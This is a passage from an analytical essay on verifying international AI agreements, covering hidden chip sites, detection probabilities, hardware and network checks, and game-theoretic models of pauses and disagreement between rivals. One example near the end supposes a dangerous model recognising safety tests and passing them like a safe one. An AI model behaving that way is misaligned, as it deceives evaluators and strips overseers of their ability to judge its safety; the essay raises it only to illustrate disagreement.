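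Undeclared chips make verification difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most of the attention goes to monitoring known facilities. It also examines how small a hidden site must be to escape inspectors, measuring size in units equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these units needs about 10 megawatts of power and a large cooling plant, so satellites can usually find it if its owner has not tried to hide it. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level.

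Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment would prevent anyone from fully ruling out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

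Whether a site of that size matters depends on how strict the limit is. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and two others would set the limit at 10²⁷. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in almost eight years. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify.

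### Checking known data centres

A data centre that has declared its chips must also show that they are not being used for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe how the operator could do this by recording every job and showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a large run. Inspectors can test the records by re-running some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

A simpler method is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group can still answer users' text queries, but the groups can't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could verify this with cameras and physical checks, without seeing any code. The slow connections might block permitted work that needs to transfer more data, such as processing video, and changes in training methods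 could make the limits less effective.

Harack and colleagues proposed a "digital perimeter" around data centres in a 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. Cankaya and colleagues developed the idea in 2026 with a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but cannot be used to reconstruct them. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the original data. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, which would check whether the data fitted the declared work.

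Random checks translate directly into a detection probability. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. By the same formula, about 390 checks would give the 0.32 probability of detection that the worked game requires.

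False alarms accumulate in the same way. AI computations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated, so an honest record can fail to match. If one honest record in a thousand did so, an honest operator would have a 32 per cent chance of being falsely accused over 390 checks, which would make the test useless. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre undetected, provided that inspectors had made sure there were no other connections. It would not directly prevent the job from running, and it would not help find hidden data centres.

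### Testing models and building checks into hardware

An agreement might permit training on condition that the resulting model passes certain safety tests. Inspectors would then need to know that the model they were testing was the one the developer uses. Some AI chips can already run code in a protected area that neither side can inspect or alter, which could confirm a model's identity without revealing how it works. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state, and that the tests are still immature.

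Aarne and Petrie's report describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would place a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke the rules. Rival states would have to trust that nobody had built a secret weakness into it. Two blocs could each supply their own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think the scheme could remain viable if overhead rose from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent.

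They also propose extensively testing a small random sample of the finished devices, for example one in every thousand. If someone had slipped a thousand compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Hardware that blocks forbidden training runs carries different risks from hardware that only reports them. A state that found a way around the block could train while the hardware still held back its rivals, which would increase its chance of winning. If the devices only report violations, rivals can respond quickly, but they also have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race.

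| Method | Stated readiness or cost |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Security processor added beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit |
| Equivalent security built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |
| Device that records hashes of data-centre traffic | For a demonstration model, about the cost of a small engineering team for a few months |
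| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Relatively little preparation, but uncertain effectiveness |

Scher and Thiergart published the first four estimates in November 2024 and said that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that solutions for monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips had been proposed but not finalised.

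Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

Even weak layers could be enough in combination. Suppose each of the six has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a given violation and a 1 per cent false alarm rate. If they are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one detects the violation, and the combined false alarm rate is about 6 per cent. With that false alarm rate, deterring a racing type in the worked game requires a detection probability of about 34 per cent, so the six layers would be enough. They would be less likely to detect a violation if they tended to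 fail together, for example because the same loyal employees kept silent both as potential whistleblowers and in interviews.

### When inspection reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal so much that it threatens the security of the side being monitored. States may then prefer an arms race to an agreement that would benefit both of them.

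A small addition to the worked game shows how this can happen. Suppose inspections expose secrets and so reduce each developer's payoff by k × d, with a larger loss under more thorough monitoring. A developer in the agreement bears this loss whether it holds or cheats, so deterring a racing type still requires a detection probability of 1/4 (ignoring false alarms). But joining the agreement is now worth 4 − kd, compared with 1 in an open race, so developers will accept inspections only if kd is at most 3.

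| Cost of exposure (k) | Highest detection probability that developers accept | Can the agreement deter racing types? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.38 | Yes, if d is between 0.25 and 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.20 | No |

In the last case, both developers would gain from an agreement if they could trust each other, and inspectors could detect enough cheating to deter both. But any inspection strong enough to deter cheating would be too extensive to be acceptable.

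Ruckle, who conceived his study as a fellow at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes how the same conflict arises inside each government. Some officials want to use inspections for spying, so they ask for more freedom of movement and more precise measurements than the treaty requires. Others want to protect their country's secrets and try to restrict both. Because the rules are usually almost the same for both sides, a government that demands more access to its rival's sites must also open its own.

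The most sensitive secrets in AI include the code and the models themselves. Scher and Thiergart compare their possible importance to a government to that of its nuclear weapons' locations. Privacy-preserving checks are meant to lower k without lowering d. Inspectors can use hashes to hold an operator to its records without reading them, and limits on connections between groups of chips require no access to code. A trusted data centre could re-run jobs and report only whether the results match.

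These methods replace trust in a rival with trust in equipment. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also reduces how much each side must trust the equipment. It splits the optical signal that carries the hashes, so the operator can see everything that reaches the inspectors, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The design does not address the secure facility that later examines the original data.

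Cryptography also can't hide everything that inspectors need to know. A chip registry reveals how much computing power a country has, and the chips' locations would help anyone planning sabotage. Chips that report only their approximate location would reveal less. Satellite images already show much of this for the largest data centres. Declaring smaller sites would expose more, but inspectors are least able to find those sites on their own.

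## An agreement over time: monitoring costs, secret advances and the shrinking response window

Inspectors have to find a violation within the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the point after which a response no longer helps. The worked game treated their chance of doing so as fixed, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the window can shrink during a pause even if both sides comply.

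Gan models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop capability research for 36 months. Gan intends the result as a test for any such agreement, including Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

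Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and advances 1 unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Its raw lag is six months. If the leader stops, however, the follower slows down. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end it has little more than its own 0.2. The first half of the gap takes 3.8 months and the second half 8.2, or 12 months in all. In general, with own research at a constant speed a, a gap G and a monthly diffusion rate δ, the catch-up time is

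ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Gan's calibration starts from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Together, these judgements imply that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured that share directly.

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the calibration, it could do this using less than 1 per cent of its computing power for capability research, instead of the usual 50 per cent. But its lead would become so small that it would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

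### The agreement game

At each review date, the two countries play a game with these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan chose the numbers behind the table for illustration. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

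The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
3. Each country then either pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, inspectors discover it at an average rate of m findings a month. If they do so within the response window, the other country can restart, and both end up in a race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

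The threat to restart is credible because the injured country gets 1.0 from a race and only 0.6 from waiting. A country considering cheating therefore compares a certain 2.5 from complying with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it is not detected in time and 1.0 if it is. It complies if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. The same calculation gave the figure of 1/4 in the worked game.

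With a window of w months, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw), so reaching 32 per cent requires m to be at least 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need. But each gains only 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race and will not pay more than that, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Write C for the payoff from a joint pause, T for a successful breakout, R for a race and η for the cost per unit of monitoring. If the two countries have the same payoffs and costs, cooperation is possible when

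ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/η,

where w is the shorter of their two windows. In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, this requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that wanted more security than deterrence alone provides would have to pay for more monitoring. Even when the condition holds, racing remains an equilibrium, as in the worked game.

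### Why the window shrinks

A pause in Gan's model stops capability research but not the construction of data centres. Computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. After a year of honest compliance, the capability gap is unchanged, but a follower that began to cheat would do its own research twice as fast. In the simple example above, raising the follower's own research from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. The time falls by less than half because extra computing power does not speed up diffusion.

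Gan's full calculation, which also lets research accelerate during the catch-up, gives similar figures:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of deterrence to each country | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

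The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but this would cost each country 1.80 for a gain of only 1.5, so both would rather race. An agreement that also froze computing power would stop the catch-up time from falling, but it would be a much bigger concession.

### What each date assumes

| Change from the baseline | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
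|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 (end of the game's range) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

The figure of 25.5 months rests on the assumptions that the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader and that inspectors verify this at no extra cost. In Gan's simulation, this commitment lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, and Gan applies the same proportional cut, about a third, to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game. The lower risk makes cooperation more valuable, so the countries are less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring. The date would still be later than in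 the baseline if the extra verification raised the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

Halving the cost of monitoring, without the safety commitment, gives the figure of 31.8 months. At that point, 4.2 months of the pause remain, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. A breakout started any later could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule, so the figure doesn't mark a point at which cooperation fails. Adding matched safety research would not change this date.

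All the dates depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. But in the calibration, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months to respond. So a breakout by the follower would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

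Similar rivals have less time to cooperate. If the two countries have equal capability and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not start at the baseline cost.

In the main calibration, the follower's own research achieves only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would. At 7 per cent, the ratio Epoch AI estimated between two large data centres in China and the US, cooperation would end at about month 8.

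### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The game assumes milder risks than Gan's simulation, in which a race at full speed has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With that figure, racing in response to a breakout would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The leader would therefore not respond, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

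Greater danger made restraint easier in the worked game because it lowered the trust threshold. In an agreement over time, it can weaken restraint by removing the punishment for cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find a case where danger helps. They model two firms that each see the other's internal progress only after a fixed delay. At low risk, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. At intermediate risk, they can if the delay is no longer than a certain maximum. With one set of invented values for the paper's formula, raising the hazard by half makes this maximum about seven times as long. At high risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace whatever the delay, because neither wants to run ahead even if its rival never responds.

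### Expiry and renewal

A detection standard that is adequate when the countries sign can later become too weak. Requiring inspectors to find any violation within a year is adequate at the start of Gan's pause. But if a follower started cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or restarting earlier.

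A series of short pauses helps only if each side can establish how far the other has got before agreeing to renew. At month 24 the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up, so it could not do so within a single five-month pause. But if it cheated undetected in one pause, it could continue in the next.

Gan does not model repeated renewal but expects it could make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose. It could also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart after stopping, their threats to do so can support earlier stopping but can also prolong the race.

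### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

The leader could instead offer money, but the laggard might doubt that the payments would continue, because the leader would have little reason to keep paying once the laggard had stopped racing and fallen far behind. Shared technology lets the laggard resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so neither side has to rely on the other's good faith.

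Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A likely reason is that a rival far behind doesn't threaten the leader enough for the leader to offer it concessions, while a rival close behind has too good a chance of winning to drop out.

In Gan's model, a narrow gap leaves too little time to respond, while a wider one leaves more time but may also mean that the leader would win most of the control in a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and find a breakout more tempting, and the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The model doesn't link the size of the gap to these shares, so it can't show which gap would be best.

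Stafford and Trager also show that their bargain does not require perfect monitoring by either side, which is consistent with Gan's result that a 32 per cent chance of detection can be enough. But the two proposals can conflict, because shared discoveries that helped the laggard develop the forbidden technology would shorten the leader's response window, as faster diffusion would. Sharing safety research avoids this in Gan's model, which assumes that safety knowledge does not speed up capability research.

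### What hidden types would change

In Gan's model, each country knows its rival's payoffs and capabilities, and the only thing it cannot see is whether that rival is secretly advancing. Every report of a violation is true. Stafford and Trager's abstract likewise describes imperfect monitoring, not private aims. In Harsanyi's terms, Gan puts all the probability on both countries being racing types, and both know this.

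Suppose instead that each government knows only its own type, and that some would get 5 rather than 3.2 from a successful breakout. Deterring them would require a response window of about 17.7 months, longer than the 12 available at the start. These governments would still sign the agreement, because they could then cheat on a rival that had paused. Every type would therefore sign (a pooling equilibrium), and rivals would learn nothing about a government's type from its signature.

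The other governments would have to decide whether to join, knowing that they might be dealing with a rival they could not deter. The table extends Gan's example to this case, assuming that the two types are independent:

| Chance that the rival cannot be deterred | Window needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 10% | about 8.2 | about 14 |
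| 20% | about 10 | about 7 |
| 30% | about 12.7 | Never |

The agreement becomes shorter mainly because a complying government expects to gain less from it and will pay less for monitoring. Deterring the ordinary racing types also takes slightly more monitoring, because they no longer trust their rivals to pause.

Conditional types have the opposite effect. Suppose a conditional government would get only 2.2 from breaking out alone, less than the 2.5 it would get from a joint pause. Even without monitoring, it would hold if it thought its rival was at least 57 per cent likely to hold too. This trust does not depend on the response window, so growing computing power would not end the agreement.

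At month 24, deterring racing types costs too much, but some monitoring could still help. A 10 per cent chance of detection would lower the required confidence to about 46 per cent. Raising the chance to 20 per cent would push the required confidence up to about 75 per cent, because the extra monitoring costs more than the reassurance is worth. As the window closes, two governments that trusted each other enough could therefore keep the pause going by moving from strict to light monitoring.

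But 18 months of strict monitoring would not have built that trust, because when monitoring deters every type, they all comply and a rival cannot tell them apart. Light monitoring from the start would expose some racing types, but others would break out successfully. A government also could not prove its good intentions by proposing light monitoring, since a government that planned to cheat would propose it too.

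*Racing to Ruin* shows that a lack of trust can limit the value of monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms known to be rational always stop eventually if news of a rival's stop takes less than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 4.7 per cent chance that its rival is rational, both race to disaster even if they would learn of a stop instantly.

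Hidden capabilities would also make the length of an agreement uncertain. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9 if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but only until month 2.5 if the follower does more of its own research and diffusion supplies 41 per cent. The follower looks the same in both cases when the pause begins, because it is six months behind and advancing at the same speed. A leader that could not tell the two cases apart would have to pay for monitoring suited to the stronger follower or risk having too little time to respond.

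## When the two sides do not share the same odds

Harsanyi's lottery gives every player the same starting odds, so their beliefs can differ only if their information does. Most models of AI races make the same assumption. But people who work on AI disagree about how likely it is to escape human control, and they might still disagree after pooling everything they know.

### Real and spurious inconsistency

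Harsanyi called a game inconsistent if no single basic distribution could have produced all the players' beliefs. In the worked game with correlated types, a conditional developer gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that its rival is conditional, while a racing developer gives odds of 0.22 to 1, a ratio of about 16 between the two. With two types on each side, a single distribution can produce both developers' beliefs only if this ratio is the same for both. If developer 1's ratio is about 16 but developer 2 thinks the types are independent, developer 2's ratio is 1 and the game is inconsistent.

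In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi proved that a consistent game has essentially only one basic distribution. He argued that analysts should use a consistent model unless they have a special reason not to.

Some inconsistencies are spurious, arising only because a player has left something its rivals know out of their types. Adding that information to the types removes the inconsistency. Suppose one developer puts the chance that the next models are dangerous at 7 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent. They may both have started at 20 per cent and then each run a private test, which raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the models are dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if they aren't. An alarm raises the estimate to 40 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 7 per cent. If the developers showed each other their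 results, both would move to 16 per cent.

An inconsistency between the players' beliefs is real if it remains once the types include everything the players know. Harsanyi extended his theory to games with real inconsistencies. Bayesian equilibrium still makes sense because it only requires each type to do the best it can given its own beliefs, wherever they came from. But the players disagree about how often each outcome will occur.

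In the worked game, a single sceptic can then prevent restraint. Suppose developer 1 accepts the odds in the correlated table, while developer 2 thinks that each side is conditional with probability 0.45, independently of the other. Because 0.45 is below the threshold of 1/2, developer 2 trains even if it is conditional. If developer 1 knows this, it trains too, although by its own odds two conditional developers could have trusted each other. If developer 1 doesn't know, it may hold while developer 2 trains.

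When the two sides hold separate odds, a player can also think that its rival is mistaken, not just less well informed. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed how to analyse a player exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose an inspector can visit one of two sites, and a developer hides a training run at one of them. The developer gains 1 if the inspector picks the wrong site and loses 1 otherwise. If both sides know that the developer can use either site, each chooses at random and the developer averages 0. Now suppose the inspector wrongly thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer can use only the northern site. The inspector then always goes north, so a developer that knows about the mistake hides its run in the south and gains 1 each time, until the inspector begins to doubt its odds.

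### Should rational people start from the same odds?

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended the common prior by arguing that differences in people's probabilities should come from differences in their information and experience. People who share a prior can still disagree once they have received their private information. But Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two such people must have the same estimate if their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

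His example, adapted here to AI, shows why the endless chain matters. Suppose four scenarios, a, b, c and d, are equally likely, and new models are dangerous in a and d. Laboratory 1 can tell only whether the scenario is one of a and b or one of c and d. Laboratory 2 can tell only whether it is d. If the true scenario is a, laboratory 1 puts the danger at 1/2 and laboratory 2 puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, yet the figures differ. The chain breaks at the next step, because laboratory 2 can't rule out c, and in c laboratory 1 would not know laboratory 2's figure.

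If the laboratories announce their estimates, they reach agreement without exchanging their evidence. Laboratory 1 learns nothing new from laboratory 2's estimate of 1/3, but the announcement makes it public that the scenario isn't d. Laboratory 1 then repeats its estimate of 1/2. In scenario c it would now have announced 0, so laboratory 2 can rule out c and moves to 1/2 as well.

Experts often continue to disagree after publishing their estimates. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. He also asked why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

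In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), Lederman replies that public disagreement doesn't prove that priors differ. Aumann's proof also requires, for example, that everyone knows which prior they share and knows that everyone else knows it. The idea that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs doesn't imply that they have this knowledge. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, know each other's estimates and still disagree.

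Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) objects to the lottery itself, which it says can be read in two ways. If the lottery only describes what players now believe about each other, the moment before it never existed, and it is meaningless to say that the players had the same beliefs then. If that moment was real, the common prior assumption has a meaning, but Gul finds it problematic and the whole approach distinctly non-Bayesian. Aumann replied that year that the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". That explains why someone might want a common prior, but a person who thinks that probabilities are as personal as tastes has no reason to accept it.

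Hanson (2006) defends the assumption of common priors by considering where priors come from. Suppose a laboratory's staff are optimistic about AI because the company hired optimists. If they accept that the hiring process had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, they have little reason to prefer their prior to anyone else's. Hanson shows that people who reason by Bayes' rule can't have different priors if they agree closely enough on how each of them got theirs. A laboratory could still insist that it attracts optimists because they understand the technology better.

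Asking people for their beliefs may not settle whether they share a prior. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) proves that as long as players' priors treat the same things as possible, some model with a common prior exactly fits their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. So even ten levels of interviews with two governments could not rule out a common prior. The common prior assumption has its strong effects when something is common knowledge.

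### Why mutual optimism cannot explain a war by itself

An open war is common knowledge between the sides fighting it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars occur only when both sides expect to gain more by fighting than by peaceful means. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay ask whether rational leaders could fight for that reason alone.

They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small cost, less than 1/6. If either refuses, both get 0. A player who thinks only about their own die would agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But then Alice knows that Bob plays only with at least a 4, so with a 4 she can at best tie. Bob reasons the same way, so both refuse to play with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so they refuse with a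 5 as well. That leaves only 6s, which always tie, and a tie isn't worth the cost, so neither player ever agrees to play.

The general proof applies to any crisis in which war requires both sides to stand firm and either side can obtain a peaceful settlement instead. It assumes that the sides share a prior and that each knows when both have chosen to fight. The steps are:

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium with war. In every situation where war occurs, each side must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, given what it knows.
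2. Average these expectations over all the situations in which war occurs. Because the sides share a prior, they give each situation the same weight. On average, each side's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting.
3. Add the two sides together. Their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. So 1 must be at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

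This result doesn't require leaders to be perfectly rational. Fey and Ramsay prove that it also holds for some leaders who are inattentive or ignore bad news, as long as they never rule out the truth and their errors follow a certain regular pattern. But it can fail if the sides have different priors, because step 2 then uses two sets of weights.

### Replies to the result

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 with *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. They objected to the assumption that either side can secure peace on its own. They argued that mutual optimism does cause war in the standard model of crisis bargaining, where one side makes a demand and the other may reject it and fight.

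Fey and Ramsay had discussed such a model. A country that isn't sure whether its rival is weak or tough may risk a high demand, which only a tough rival rejects. The rejection reveals that the rival is tough, and the country would then rather settle, but the model gives it no chance to make a new offer. Fey and Ramsay conclude that optimism doesn't cause the war, because one side has lost it by the time the war begins. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to measure optimism before the demand or after the rejection, and partly about whether real governments get another chance to talk. Fey and Ramsay's result suits rivals with a "hot line", where one side would always want to call with an offer that the other would accept.

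Others drop the common prior. In Smith and Stam's 2004 model, the sides start from different beliefs, and war is one possible result. Fey and Ramsay criticised the model in 2006, and Smith and Stam replied. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay show that rational players with different priors are mathematically equivalent to players who share a prior but process information badly. They prefer to assume bad processing because it explains where the disagreement comes from, but they call the choice largely a matter of taste.

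### Two developers who each expect to win

Suppose the two sides in the earlier bargaining example are developers, each equally likely to be strong or weak. Racing lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1, while a verified pause is worth 0.5 to each. The race seems to be worth 0.55 to a strong developer. But if the race happens only when both refuse the pause, the developer should reason as Alice did. A weak rival would accept the pause, so a rival that refuses must be strong. The race is worth only 0.4 against a strong rival, so the developer should accept the pause.

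The result changes if either developer can start the race alone. A strong developer then also beats weak rivals that wanted the pause, so it does better by always refusing the pause. In two thirds of the resulting races, one side is weak and would rather have paused. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if one side can start a war alone and war sometimes occurs, it must sometimes occur when only one side is optimistic.

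AI development is closer to this second case, because a developer that stops can't make its rival stop. Two developers who each expect to win might well stay in the race, but private information alone would not keep them there. At least one would also have to be unable to get a pause or to trust it. If either side could bind both to a pause by asking for it, and each knew that the other was declining to ask, at least one would have reason to ask. The argument also requires each developer to see that the other is racing, because a developer learns nothing from a training run its rival keeps secret.

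The developers may instead disagree openly. Suppose each is 65 per cent sure of winning, knows that the other is too, and thinks the other is wrong. Neither changes its estimate when the other refuses an offer. Each wants at least 0.55 to stop, and they have only 1 to divide, so the race continues even though a pause would spare both the cost of racing. In general, no division satisfies both if the two developers' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of the race. If the race cost each developer 0.2, both would accept an equal split.

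### Disagreement that shared data may not settle

In *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, Gul (1997) describes two gamblers who can bet that a die has come up high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3). The first knows whether the number is even, and the second knows whether it is prime. If the number is 2, the first gambler knows only that it is even, so she thinks high is twice as likely as low. But if she sees the second bet on low, she infers that the number is prime and therefore 2, and she bets on low too. If she were sure the die was fair and thought he had bet on low only because he believed it was loaded, she would learn nothing from his bet.

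Developers' estimates of AI risk can differ for both reasons. One laboratory may have seen a model misbehave in a test, and can share the results. But two laboratories with the same results may still disagree about what they mean. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) studies two people with different priors who observe the same endless series of signals. Earlier work had shown that they end up agreeing if they are certain how to interpret the signals. The paper finds that they may never agree if they are uncertain how to interpret them.

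For example, suppose an optimist puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 per cent, and a pessimist puts it at 40 per cent. The model passes three independent tests. If both think that a safe model passes each test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time, their estimates fall to 0.06 and 0.7 per cent, and the disagreement hardly matters. But suppose the pessimist thinks that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass them as often as a safe one. The optimist still falls to 0.06 per cent while the pessimist stays at 40, so the shared data have widened the gap. To close it, the laboratories would need a test whose results they both interpret the same way, and it would help to agree on the interpretation before running it.

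In a game, a disagreement like this looks like a difference in type. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk of losing control at 8 per cent always races. One that puts it at 30 per cent would hold back if it were at least 26 per cent sure that its rival would too. If each knows the other's estimate, the pessimist expects the optimist to race, so it races too. Proof of good intentions would not help, because neither developer doubts that the other means well.

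However, people with different priors can sometimes make deals that people with the same prior could not. Suppose an optimist agrees to halt if a joint test finds a certain danger. A halt would lower the optimist's payoff by 4 and raise the pessimist's by 4. The optimist puts the chance of a halt at 5 per cent, so it expects to lose 0.2. The pessimist puts it at 40 per cent and expects to gain 1.6. If the pessimist offers a concession worth 1 in return for the agreement, both expect to gain overall. If the difference came from private information instead, the pessimist would have to wonder what the optimist knew that made it willing to sign. Economists have proved that two people with a common prior can't both expect to gain from such a bet if their willingness to make it is common knowledge.

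### What a modeller can use instead

A modeller can represent lasting disagreement about AI risk directly by giving each player its own prior. But each additional prior is another number to choose, and a modeller who chooses freely can explain almost any race after the fact. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that dropping the common prior doesn't mean that anything can happen. In the dice game, Alice and Bob would play only if they actually disagreed about the dice.

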